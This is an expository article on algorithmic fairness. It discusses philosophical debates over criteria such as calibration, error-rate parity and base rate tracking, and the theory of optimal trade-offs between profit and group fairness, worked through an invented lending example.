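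1. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its exact chance of landing heads.
2. Chance also sends each person to room A or room B.
3. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and the labels are unrelated to the rooms. No other algorithm can be expected to predict as well. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair.

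He then puts 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. If the coins land exactly as their labels suggest, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other metrics all differ:

| Metric | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
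| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

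Calibration within groups is the only criterion the example doesn't violate. It must hold here because each score is the person's true chance. Thorndike proposed the last ratio in the table in 1971. It also appears in a 2017 paper by Thomas Miconi, which is Hedden's source for it.

The metrics differ because room A contains clear cases and room B contains close ones. An error rate averages over a whole group, including people far from the cut-off, so it depends on the mix of people as well as on the rule. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, also explains the invented lender's unequal error rates.

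Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten criteria in the table, although violating one may be evidence of some other fault, such as reliance on a proxy for group membership. He argues separately that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. If the same score implied different chances in different groups, the right conclusion to draw from a person's score would depend on their group, which seems to him to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is sufficient.

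A variant in one of Hedden's footnotes shows why calibration is less secure as a requirement of fairness than the table suggests. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Only an algorithm that uses the room can be calibrated in both. Many people think fairness forbids using group membership, so they would consider an algorithm that ignored the rooms fair even though it was miscalibrated. Hedden would rather give up the ban than calibration, but he relies here on a much less obvious intuition than in the original case.

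### What randomly filled rooms can prove

Hedden accepts that his rooms are unlike races or genders. No one has oppressed the people in room B for being there, and being there did not affect their coins. He replies that a single counterexample, however unrealistic, refutes a claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. He also extends the case to real behavior, with borrowers assigned at random to two rooms and any calibrated algorithm predicting whether they will default on their loans. Past injustice may have shaped their finances, but he argues that the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

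This refutes the claim that a fair algorithm must have equal error rates for every pair of groups, but not the narrower claim that it must have equal error rates for groups that a society has wronged, because randomly filled rooms are not such groups. Lazar and Stone (2023) make a similar point in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* by adding features that the example leaves out. If people play the game repeatedly, with benefits and burdens attached to the predictions, the unequal errors start to look less fair, and they look worse still if there is systematic injustice in the background. We therefore cannot assume that an intuition about the simplified game still holds once these features are added.

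The coins also differ from people in what the predictor knows. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others. They distinguish predictions that use information about one individual, like a coin's label, from predictions that draw on data about other people, as most credit scores do. No one can predict a coin flip better than by using the label, but a lender chooses which facts to collect and could often predict better by collecting more. Because the coin case contains no avoidable errors, it cannot show whether such errors are unfair.

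Other invented cases suggest that statistics cannot settle which criteria fairness requires. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two systems for directing police, one that forecasts crime from historical records and one that detects offenses on camera as they happen. Both track crime patterns, and both burden some groups more than others. The forecasts still seem more troubling if structural injustice shaped the records, and the paper argues that the main statistical and causal theories cannot fully explain why. This kind of intuition can expose a gap in a theory, but it does not determine how much weight a police department should give the difference.

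### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Hedden's case for calibration depends on the idea that a calibrated score has the same evidential value whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it does not, because people belong to many groups at once. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80 percent chance of some outcome, to people who differ in race, age and sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her score suggests different chances depending on how one classifies her:

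| Group | Share with the outcome among members who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex, since 92.5 percent of men who score 8 have the outcome. Choosing which group gives Emily's own probability is the *reference class problem*, which goes back to the 19th-century logician John Venn. Anyone who says that her 8 means the same as a black man's 8 because the algorithm is calibrated by race is assuming that race is the right reference class for both.

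Calibration in every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it. For any other predictor, one can define a group of the people it gets wrong. Knowing the right reference class for each person would not support the argument for calibration either, because a judge or lender with that knowledge could look up the right probability directly and would not need the assurance calibration is supposed to give.

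A defender can make the weaker claim that scores mean the same on average across racial groups. Hu thinks this is little comfort to someone whose own score is misleading. Researchers have also developed *multicalibration*, which calibrates a score within many overlapping groups. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that when many predictions are made at once, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across a population, even though they cannot solve it for one individual. Hu objects to multicalibration because an imperfect score must remain miscalibrated for some groups.

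Hu refutes the claim that calibration by race guarantees an accurate reading of each person's score. Calibration by race still has value, as Hu acknowledges. If a lender's scores understate repayment among black applicants, checking calibration lets the lender find and correct the mistake. But Hu's argument weakens calibration's special status, since Hu finds the same problem in any group statistic offered as a guarantee of fairness to individuals.

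### Base rates as the standard

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva (2024) takes the idea that differences in treatment need a matching difference between the people treated and applies it to groups. His *base rate tracking* criterion requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The invented lender meets this criterion because both differences are 0.12.

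Every score that is calibrated within groups also satisfies base rate tracking, since its average in each group equals the base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration and still conflicts with equalized odds. In the loan example, suppose would-be repayers had the same average score y in both groups, and would-be defaulters the same average x, as equalized odds requires. The groups' overall averages would then differ by 0.12 × (y − x). Base rate tracking requires them to differ by 0.12, the difference between the base rates, so y − x must be 1, which only a perfect predictor achieves.

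In 2022 Eva used a case about car insurance to argue that fairness does not require calibration. An algorithm scores drivers by their credit records alone, and the four groups of drivers are the same size:

| Drivers | True risk, per 80 drivers | Predicted risk, per 80 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3 | 4 |
| Young, bad credit | 3 | 8 |
| Old, good credit | 2 | 4 |
| Old, bad credit | 4 | 8 |

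The average true risk is 3 for both age groups and the average prediction is 6, so base rate tracking holds. Calibration by age fails, because a prediction of 4 corresponds to a true risk of 3 among the young and 2 among the old. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. Hu disagrees, because leniency toward old drivers with bad credit does nothing for old drivers with good credit, and because the algorithm sorts young drivers by a fact that has no bearing on their risk. Hu also observes that writers in this debate test intuitions about different things, such as fairness to groups, fairness to individuals and fair procedure, so Eva and Hu may be answering different questions about the same table.

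The underlying intuition also has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where screening everyone's bags seems fair even though some passengers pose more risk.

Eva prefers comparing groups to comparing individuals because individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are. One could use a second algorithm to find the traits that best predict repayment and measure similarity by those, but then someone has to show that the second algorithm is fair. Equally accurate models may also use different traits and so classify different people as similar.

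### Equal concern and the cost of errors

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is ill-suited to measuring fairness because it concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to act. To act, a lender or judge must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and Hellman thinks fairness requires weighing mistakes the same way for each group.

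Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, develop a related view, that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups. Unequal concern leads to different cut-offs. In the loan example, if a lender gives weight F to a wrong approval and R to a wrong refusal, the best cut-off is F/(F + R). With both weights at 1, it is 0.5. A lender that gave half as much weight to wrongly refusing members of B would use a cut-off of 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, for them.

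An outsider who sees only decisions may not be able to detect this. Since no applicant has a score between 0.4 and 0.8, the lender would approve the same people with either cut-off. Hellman suggests looking at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and Babic and Johnson King also treat a difference in this ratio as initial evidence of unfairness. The lender's ratio is 10/20 in A and 4/32 in B, although the lender weighs errors the same way in both groups. Hellman accepts that the ratio is only suggestive, because it also depends on base rates. Hedden's rooms show that it can differ even when base rates are equal.

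Using different cut-offs for different groups doesn't always mean unequal concern for them, either. Long argues that if the same error does more harm to one group, valuing everyone's losses equally may require a different cut-off for that group. For example, a month in jail might cause a poor defendant to lose their home but do little harm to a rich one.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict* (Raghavan 2024) collects several other arguments for attending to error rates. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro says that a group with higher error rates is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. A rule that forbids unequal errors also gives a lender a reason to collect data that predict well for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further problem, *evidentiary unfairness*. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict success, so those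 who would repay have trouble showing it. In the loan example, this happens to people who score 0.4 but would repay.

How strong these arguments are depends on what the decision leads to. Wrongly rating more black defendants as high risk seems unfair if the rating leads to jail, but much less so if it leads to an offer of services.

### Avoidable inaccuracy for disadvantaged groups

Lazar and Stone hold that predictions can be unjust even before anyone acts on them. They consider a model just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. Their backward-looking reason is that data collection has long treated advantaged people as the normal case, which calls for a remedy. Their forward-looking reason is that a model that works worse for disadvantaged people helps keep the injustice going.

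A change to the loan example shows how this differs from calibration. Suppose that the 0.4 given to B's 80 weak applicants is only an average. Twenty of them have paid rent reliably and have a 0.7 chance of repaying, and the other 60 have a 0.3 chance. The old score is still calibrated in B, because 14 + 18 = 32 of the 80 are expected to repay. But if the lender checked rent records, it could also approve the 20 reliable renters:

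| | B, without rent records | B, with rent records | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Right decisions | 64% | 72% | 70% |

The lender's expected profit would rise from 42 to 50, before subtracting the cost of the records, and nobody in A would lose anything. If B is a disadvantaged group, the old score violates Lazar and Stone's principle. It satisfies Hedden's criterion for A and B, although Hu could point out that it is miscalibrated for renters.

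Infra-marginality does not count as an injustice of this kind, so Lazar and Stone can agree with Hedden that the coin algorithm wrongs nobody. They consider avoidable inaccuracy worse if it results from past injustice or if a powerful institution adopts the model. The principle does not define "disproportionately". A lender can apply it only after looking for better data, but of the views discussed here, it gives the most direct reason to do so.

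### Matching criteria to the causes of a disparity

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, try to dissolve the conflict by asking how the data came about. They start from *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same score had they belonged to another group. Which group criterion a counterfactually fair score satisfies then depends on why group and outcome are related in the data:

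| Source of the relation | Invented lending example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The groups are equally creditworthy, but credit files make 30 strong applicants in B look weak | Independence |
| Selection on the outcome | The lender's database keeps every default from B but only some from A | Separation |
| Selection on the predictors | Branch staff discourage people with high incomes in B from applying | Sufficiency |

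In the first example, a score that corrected the files would have the same distribution in both groups. In the second, repayers in group A resemble those in group B, and the same is true of defaulters, so a score that ignores group membership satisfies separation. In the third, applicants' incomes differ between the groups, but people with the same income repay at the same rate, so sufficiency holds.

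On this view, the lender owes its applicants counterfactual fairness, and the three group criteria are ways to test for it in different circumstances. The view also gives independence a better defense than usual. Hedden notes that many researchers reject independence because even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ, but that objection assumes the recorded base rates are right.

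A lender can pass the matching test without being counterfactually fair, because it can equalize its selection rates by choosing at random in one group. The test also requires the lender to know which causal story is true, and the lender's data may fit more than one. If several causes operate together, there may be no matching group criterion.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection to asking what would have happened had someone belonged to another race or sex. They argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, that social categories consist partly of the traits that go with them. If being steered toward mathematics is part of what it is to be male in some society, one cannot change a person's sex in the hypothetical while keeping their degree the same. Naftali Weinberger defends the causal approach by treating signals of race or sex, rather than the categories themselves,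 as the causes.

### Looking beyond the single decision

Ben Green, who studies public policy and information at the University of Michigan, wrote with Hu in 2018 that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness was "mistaking the map for the territory". Green later proposed "substantive algorithmic fairness". According to Raghavan, Green considers attention to individual decisions too narrow and thinks an institution should identify the injustices behind a disparity and try to remedy them.

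Green's 2026 book, *Algorithmic Realism*, turns this into a method for data scientists. Hendrix (2026) interviewed him about it in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*. Green contrasts realism, which judges an algorithm by its effects in the world, with "algorithmic formalism", his name for the usual way of teaching and practicing data science. One of his examples is a project he worked on in Memphis after college, where his team built a model to predict which properties needed investment. The city had no money to act on the predictions, and the team's web platform soon stopped working, so better scores on accuracy or fairness metrics would not have changed the outcome. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, similarly argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and that researchers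 should study the organizations that use them.

Following this advice, the invented lender might offer its weak applicants small loans to build a credit record, instead of refusing them. The theorems would still apply to its scores. As Raghavan says of similar proposals in criminal justice, the errors would remain unequal, but they matter less when the decision offers help than when it imposes a penalty.

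Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion from a very different starting point. He compares algorithms to congestion charges, which may burden poor drivers. A government can keep the charge and address inequality by cutting taxes for low earners. Similarly, it can keep an accurate score and change the cut-offs, the law or the background conditions. He adds that such reforms may be politically impossible, in which case there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

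Neither approach specifies where a loan officer should set the cut-off until the reforms are in place. Lazar and Stone also worry that engineers who adjust predictions to build their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Green accepts that which social hierarchies to reduce, and how, is politically contested. A government can settle such questions through elections and legislation, but a private lender may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to address them.

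## Theory of the best attainable trade-offs between performance and group fairness

A lender that has chosen a fairness criterion must still choose among the many rules that satisfy it, some of which are far less profitable than others. Theorists have worked out which rules sacrifice the least profit at each level of fairness. These rules make up the Pareto frontier between performance and fairness, and no way of training or adjusting an algorithm can improve on it without better data.

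### The frontier in the loan example

The hypothetical lender earns the most, 42, by approving the 70 strong applicants (those at 0.8). Its selection rates are then 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Each group has 100 members, so one decision changes a selection rate by one percentage point. Refusing a strong applicant in A costs 0.6, while approving a weak applicant (one at 0.4) in B costs 0.2. The cheapest way to equalize selection rates is therefore to approve 30 more people in B, which reduces profit to 36. Refusing 30 strong applicants in A instead would reduce it to 24.

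Equal opportunity lowers profit slightly more, to 34. The true positive rate in B has to rise from 0.33 to 0.67, so the lender must approve 16 more applicants who would repay. Only 40 percent of weak applicants repay, so this takes 40 more loans to them.

| Extra loans in B | Profit | Selection rate in B (A: 0.50) | True positive rate in B (A: 0.67) | Positive predictive value in B (A: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
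| 0 | 42 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 34 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The lender starts at predictive parity and moves further from it with every extra loan. The gap in positive predictive value reaches 0.24 at equal selection rates and 0.267 at equal opportunity.

All five rows are on the frontier between profit and equal opportunity. The last row is not on the frontier between profit and equal selection rates, because B's rate there is 10 points above A's, and the lender could earn a profit of 38 with a gap of the same size. A regulator might accept less than full equality. In hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's. This lender starts at 40 percent and would reach 80 percent with 20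 extra loans.

Equalized odds lowers the lender's earnings much more. Under equal opportunity, the false positive rate is 0.54 in B and 0.25 in A, and the lender can't close that gap by approving more people in B. Its best option is the rule described earlier that gives both groups a true positive rate of 0.38 and a false positive rate of 0.14. That rule earns 28, a third less than the maximum.

### Why the best rules are group-specific cut-offs

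In every row of the table, the lender approves the applicants with the highest scores in each group, and in every row after the first it uses a lower cutoff for B than for A. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that group-specific cutoffs like these are optimal when selection rates must be equal and when false positive rates must be equal. They were writing about bail, but the argument also applies to loans.

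For selection rates, once the lender has fixed how many people to approve in each group, it clearly earns the most by approving those with the highest scores. For error rates, the proof shows that any other rule allows a profitable swap. Suppose the lender approves some weak applicants in a group while refusing strong ones. It could replace one weak applicant, who adds 0.6 expected defaulters, with three strong applicants, who together add the same number. The false positive rate stays the same, but expected repayers rise from 0.4 to 2.4. Similarly, replacing two weak applicants with one strong one keeps the true positive rate the same but reduces expected defaulters.

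Without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies the same cut-off to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also see this rule as fair in one sense, because it holds all individuals to the same standard. In their account, a court that equalizes detention rates gives up both some public safety and the common standard.

Their theorem assumes that no two people have the same score. The loan example breaks this assumption, since the lender must pick 30 of the 80 people in B who all have a score of 0.4, and can only do so by drawing lots. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that cut-offs for each group remain optimal in a broader setting if the lender may randomize at the cut-off.

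*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows that equalized odds can require lotteries even without ties. Each group has its own ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. Equalized odds puts both groups at the same point, so a pair of cut-offs can achieve it only where the curves cross, and they may not cross at a useful point. A lender can also reach points below a group's curve by choosing at random between two cut-offs. The attainable points are those on or below both curves, so the group whose outcomes are harder to predict sets the limit. Hardt and colleagues consider the resulting incentive to collect better data an advantage.

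They also proved that the lender needs only the score and the group to find the best fair rule. Given any fair rule that uses the whole credit file, the lender can draw, for each applicant, a random person with the same score and group, and apply the rule to that person's file instead. If the score is the true probability of repayment, the rest of the file adds no information about whether the applicant will repay, so profit and error rates stay the same. A lender can therefore train an accurate score first and adjust its decisions for fairness afterwards. If the score is slightly wrong, the extra loss is at most proportional to the error in the score's distribution within each group and outcome.

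### What each step towards equality costs

A lender may want to narrow a gap without closing it. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best rules for this case by subtracting a penalty for unfairness from performance. Suppose the invented lender pays μ for each percentage point by which A's selection rate exceeds B's. Approving someone with score p is then worth 2p − 1 − μ in A and 2p − 1 + μ in B, so the cut-offs are

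0.5 + μ/2 in A and 0.5 − μ/2 in B.

At μ = 0.2 they are 0.6 and 0.4, and the lender is indifferent about B's weak applicants. Any lower penalty changes nothing, and any higher penalty makes the lender close the whole gap. No penalty makes it choose a gap of 0.10 in particular. Weighted sums have this weakness whenever the frontier is a straight line, so a lender that wants an intermediate point has to set a limit on the gap instead.

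For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the score, because approving a person changes the true positive rate only if that person would repay. A penalty of 0.24 per percentage point gives cut-offs of 0.625 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

Menon and Williamson also give a formula for the total loss in performance, which adds up the distances between the score and the original cut-off for everyone whose decision changes. In the loan example each distance is 0.1 and profit falls by twice that, so 30 changed decisions cost 6. The formula shows why a first step towards equality often reduces performance only slightly. Suppose the scores of B's weak applicants were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5 instead of all being 0.4. The lender would start with those just under 0.5, so the first ten extra loans would cost 0.25, the next ten 0.75 and the ten after that 1.25. Equal selection rates would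 cost 2.25 instead of 6.

When unfairness is measured as a difference in rates between groups, the frontier is convex, so each equal reduction in the gap lowers the lender's profit by at least as much as the one before. Otherwise, the lender could do better by randomizing between a rule with a larger gap and one with a smaller gap. If the most profitable rule already has a gap the lender can accept, the lender loses no profit by meeting that limit. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the optimal rules for any limit on the gap, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the theory to people who belong to several protected groups at once.

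All this assumes that the lender may treat the groups differently. If it cannot use group membership, Menon and Williamson's optimal cut-off for each person depends on how likely someone with their data is to belong to the favored group. In the loan example, 5 in 7 strong applicants belong to A, compared with 5 in 13 weak ones, so the lender can help B only by approving weak applicants from both groups. Approving a third of them narrows the selection gap from 0.30 to 0.20 and costs 8.7, while a lender that could approve weak applicants from B alone would achieve the same reduction for 2. To equalize selection rates, the lender would have to approve everyone, which would leave a profit of 16. A ban on using group membership can therefore make equality far more expensive, especially if the lender's other data reveal little about which group an applicant belongs to.

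### Frontiers that favor less likely successes

The results so far cover a few familiar metrics. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, cover many more at once. They consider a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome and allow every rule that the available data permit, including rules that use the group. Two sets of numbers describe what is at stake:

- The decision-maker's utility in each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The only restriction is that the right decision must be worth more than the wrong one.
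- The benefit or harm to the person in each cell. These numbers have no restrictions and can differ between groups.

The fairness score can be any function of the groups' average benefits. Each average can be taken over everyone in the group, only those with a given outcome, or only those who received a given decision. This form covers selection rates, true positive rates, predictive values and the average benefit of the worst-off group.

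Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier applies a single cut-off to the probability of success in each group, but in some groups the best rule may approve the people *below* the cut-off.

Their proof swaps decisions between pairs of people, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Approving someone whose probability of the outcome is p changes the decision-maker's expected utility and the group's total benefit by amounts that are each linear in p. The best rule for a given average benefit approves people for whom some weighted sum of these two changes is positive. That sum is also linear in p, so it crosses zero at most once. If it increases with p, the rule approves people above the crossing, and if it decreases, the rule approves people below it.

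A downward slope requires that approval helps some people and harms others. Wilms and Heitz simulate a case that could describe a medical treatment. The hospital gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, so its best cut-off is a one-third chance of illness. A sick patient gains 1 from treatment, and a healthy one loses 1 through side effects. The average chance of illness is 0.625 in one group and 0.45 in the other, so the first group benefits more. If fairness means a small gap in average benefit, the hospital can improve its fairness score by making the first group worse off:

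| Change in the first group | Cost to hospital | Benefit removed | Cost per unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat someone with a 0.10 chance of illness | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Refuse someone with a 0.60 chance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Refuse someone with a 0.95 chance | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The step that sacrifices the least performance is to treat people who are probably healthy. Once the hospital treats everyone in the group, the next best step is to refuse the patients most likely to be ill. In the simulation, rules that do this make up the whole frontier for gaps below 0.18.

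No hospital should want such a rule. It is on the frontier only because the fairness score improves whenever the gap shrinks, however the hospital shrinks it. If the score were the average benefit of the worse-off group, harming the other group would not improve it, and the hospital would stop treating people in the worse-off group who are more likely to be harmed than helped. This reversal can't occur with selection rates or true and false positive rates, because every approval counts as a benefit under these measures. It can occur with predictive parity, since a decision-maker can lower a group's positive predictive value by selecting the members least likely to succeed.

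The theorem handles one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds, and it assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities. Locating the frontier requires only the distribution of those probabilities in each group, which an auditor could use to measure how far an existing system is from the best attainable one. Applying a rule on the frontier still requires a good prediction for each person.

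### When information about the group helps

In *Algorithm Design*, the economists Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) study how the frontier depends on the data. They measure each group's average error. One algorithm is better than another if neither group's error is larger, the gap between the two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. Their *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of attainable error pairs that no other attainable pair improves on in this sense.

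The shape of the frontier depends on which group has the lower error under the rule that is best for group A, and which has the lower error under the rule that is best for group B. The data are *group-balanced* if each group has the lower error under its own best rule, and *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both rules. With balanced data, the frontier trades one group's accuracy against the other's, and it never includes a rule that leaves both groups worse off than another available rule would. With skewed data, the frontier can have a further stretch along which the gap between the groups' errors narrows only as both errors rise, or as one rises while the other stays the same.

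The loan example is skewed towards A. If every wrong decision counts as an error, the most profitable rule has an error rate of 0.30 in A and 0.36 in B, and no rule based on these scores has a lower rate for either group. The lender can close the gap only by making more mistakes about A, for example by approving 30 of its weak applicants, which does not help B. Liang and colleagues do not say whether this is desirable, but they note that some people accept such losses. In one experiment on sharing money, 31 percent of subjects chose allocations that were more equal but worse for everyone.

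Balanced data arise when the same fact predicts different outcomes in different groups. Liang and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of address might be a good sign among high earners, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among low earners, who move after evictions. Suppose half of each group moves often. Among high earners, 70 percent of frequent movers and 30 percent of the others repay, and among low earners the figures are reversed. A lender that does not know applicants' income groups can approve the frequent movers, with an error of 0.3 for high earners and 0.7 for low earners, or approve the others, which reverses the errors. If it knows each applicant's income group, its error can be 0.3 for both groups, so withholding that information makes its decisions less accurate and less fair.

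When data are skewed, knowing each person's group helps only some designers. In the loan example, it does not lower the smallest error attainable in either group, so a designer who cares about accuracy, or about the worse-off group, gains nothing. A designer who wants equal errors does gain, because using the group as an input allows both errors to be 0.36. Without it, the lender would have to refuse a third of the strong applicants in both groups to equalize the errors, and both would be 0.40.

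Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator that controls the data while the lender chooses the algorithm and cares only about accuracy. The regulator can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise. They show that the regulator can get the lender to choose any outcome that the lender likes at least as much as deciding with no information. To do this, the regulator reduces each applicant's file to a recommendation that the lender does best by following.

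The same idea works for selection rates in the loan example. With no information, the lender would approve everyone and earn 16. Suppose instead that a regulator flags the 50 strong applicants in A and, in B, the 20 strong applicants and 30 weak ones, and tells the lender only who is flagged. Of the flagged applicants, 68 percent repay, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the lender approves the flagged applicants, rejects the others and earns 36. The lender's algorithm never receives an applicant's group, but two people with the same score can receive different flags because they belong to different groups. Liang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to say whether the procedure as a whole treats groups differently in the legal sense.

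Banning an input, such as a test score, is a cruder kind of regulation. Suppose a test identifies good applicants perfectly in one group and gets 40 percent wrong in the other, and without it all decisions are coin flips. Banning the test equalizes the error rates at 50 percent. A regulator that can use group identity does better by adding noise to the test in the first group only, which gives an error rate of 40 percent in both. Liang and colleagues find that when group identity is available, banning any other input that would change decisions for the worse-off group is bad for every designer. When group identity is not available, a designer who cares enough about equality may prefer a ban. They apply this to college admissions, where the US Supreme Court's ruling against race-conscious admissions may give some universities more reason to drop test scores.

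A designer could also remove group information from the data before anyone builds a model. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, features that reveal nothing about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also carry no information about the outcome. Features that hide the group only partly can remain useful. The best attainable trade-off between hiding the group and predicting the outcome gets worse as base rates move apart.

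### When the trade-off comes from faulty data

The frontiers described so far rest on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are correct. Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that the data used to build the algorithm and the data used to evaluate it have the same distribution. If the records are biased, a measured trade-off may be an artefact of that bias, and a fairness constraint can make decisions more accurate.

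Change the loan example so that B is exactly like A, with 50 strong and 50 weak applicants, but the lender's records wrongly list half of B's repayers as defaulters. B's strong applicants now appear to repay at a rate of 0.4 and its weak ones at 0.2. A lender that trusts the records approves nobody in B. Equal opportunity would make it approve B's 50 strong applicants:

| Rule | Profit according to the records | True profit |
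|---|---|---|
| Highest recorded profit | 30 | 30 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 60 |

The fairness constraint doubles the lender's actual profit and gives the best rule possible with these data, although it appears to cut profit by a third in the flawed records. The constraint works because the errors are random, which makes the repayers who remain in B's records a representative sample of all its repayers. The lender therefore still measures B's true positive rate correctly, even though it badly underestimates B's base rate.

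*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate rule even when records mislabel or omit successes in one group. Omissions are common in lending, where a bank sees outcomes only for people it approved. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta and colleagues, 2020) argues that accuracy and fairness can conflict on biased data but be achieved together on an ideal distribution. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick and colleagues, 2019) simulated biased labels and found that accuracy and fairness could rise together when accuracy was measured against the unbiased labels. An experiment that tests a model on the same biased records used to train it would miss this improvement.

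These results depend on Blum and Stangl's assumption that the groups are alike apart from the bias. Suppose B actually had 20 strong and 80 weak applicants, and the records again lost half of its repayers. Under equal opportunity, the lender would maximize its recorded profit by approving B's 20 strong applicants and only 25 of A's 50. True profit would fall from 30 to 27, whereas with correct records it could be 42. If the records had been right from the start, the constraint would only reduce profit.

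The lender often can't tell from its data which case applies. Hardt and colleagues construct two scenarios with different causes but the same joint distribution of group, outcome and score. In the first, the best score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the second, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. No test based only on group, outcome and score can distinguish the two scenarios. The lender needs other evidence of how the records came about, such as an audit of past decisions or the results of lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

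### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The frontier is also relevant to the US legal doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it serves a legitimate goal. It can still be unlawful if there is a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another practice that serves the same goal with less disparity.

If the lender approved only A's strong applicants, such an alternative would exist, since the most profitable rule also has a smaller gap in selection rates. If the lender already used the most profitable rule, narrowing the gap further would reduce profit, so whether an alternative existed would depend on how large a loss still counts as serving the same goal. If a court treated a loss of 2 as negligible, group-specific cut-offs could narrow the gap from 0.30 to 0.20, but the law may forbid them. A lender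 that had to treat people with the same score alike could narrow it only to about 0.28 for the same loss.

The distinction is less clear for a trained model. Wilms and Heitz found that a model with no access to the protected attribute had learned rules close to group-specific cut-offs, because its other inputs were correlated with the group. They ask whether the law should treat such a model differently from one with explicit cut-offs.

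A plaintiff might do better to look for new data. In the earlier version of the loan example that adds rent records, profit rises to 50 and the gap in selection rates falls to 0.10, with the same cut-off for everyone. No rule based on the old scores does nearly as well. A frontier computed from a company's existing inputs can therefore show the best those inputs allow, but it can't rule out a less discriminatory alternative using other data.

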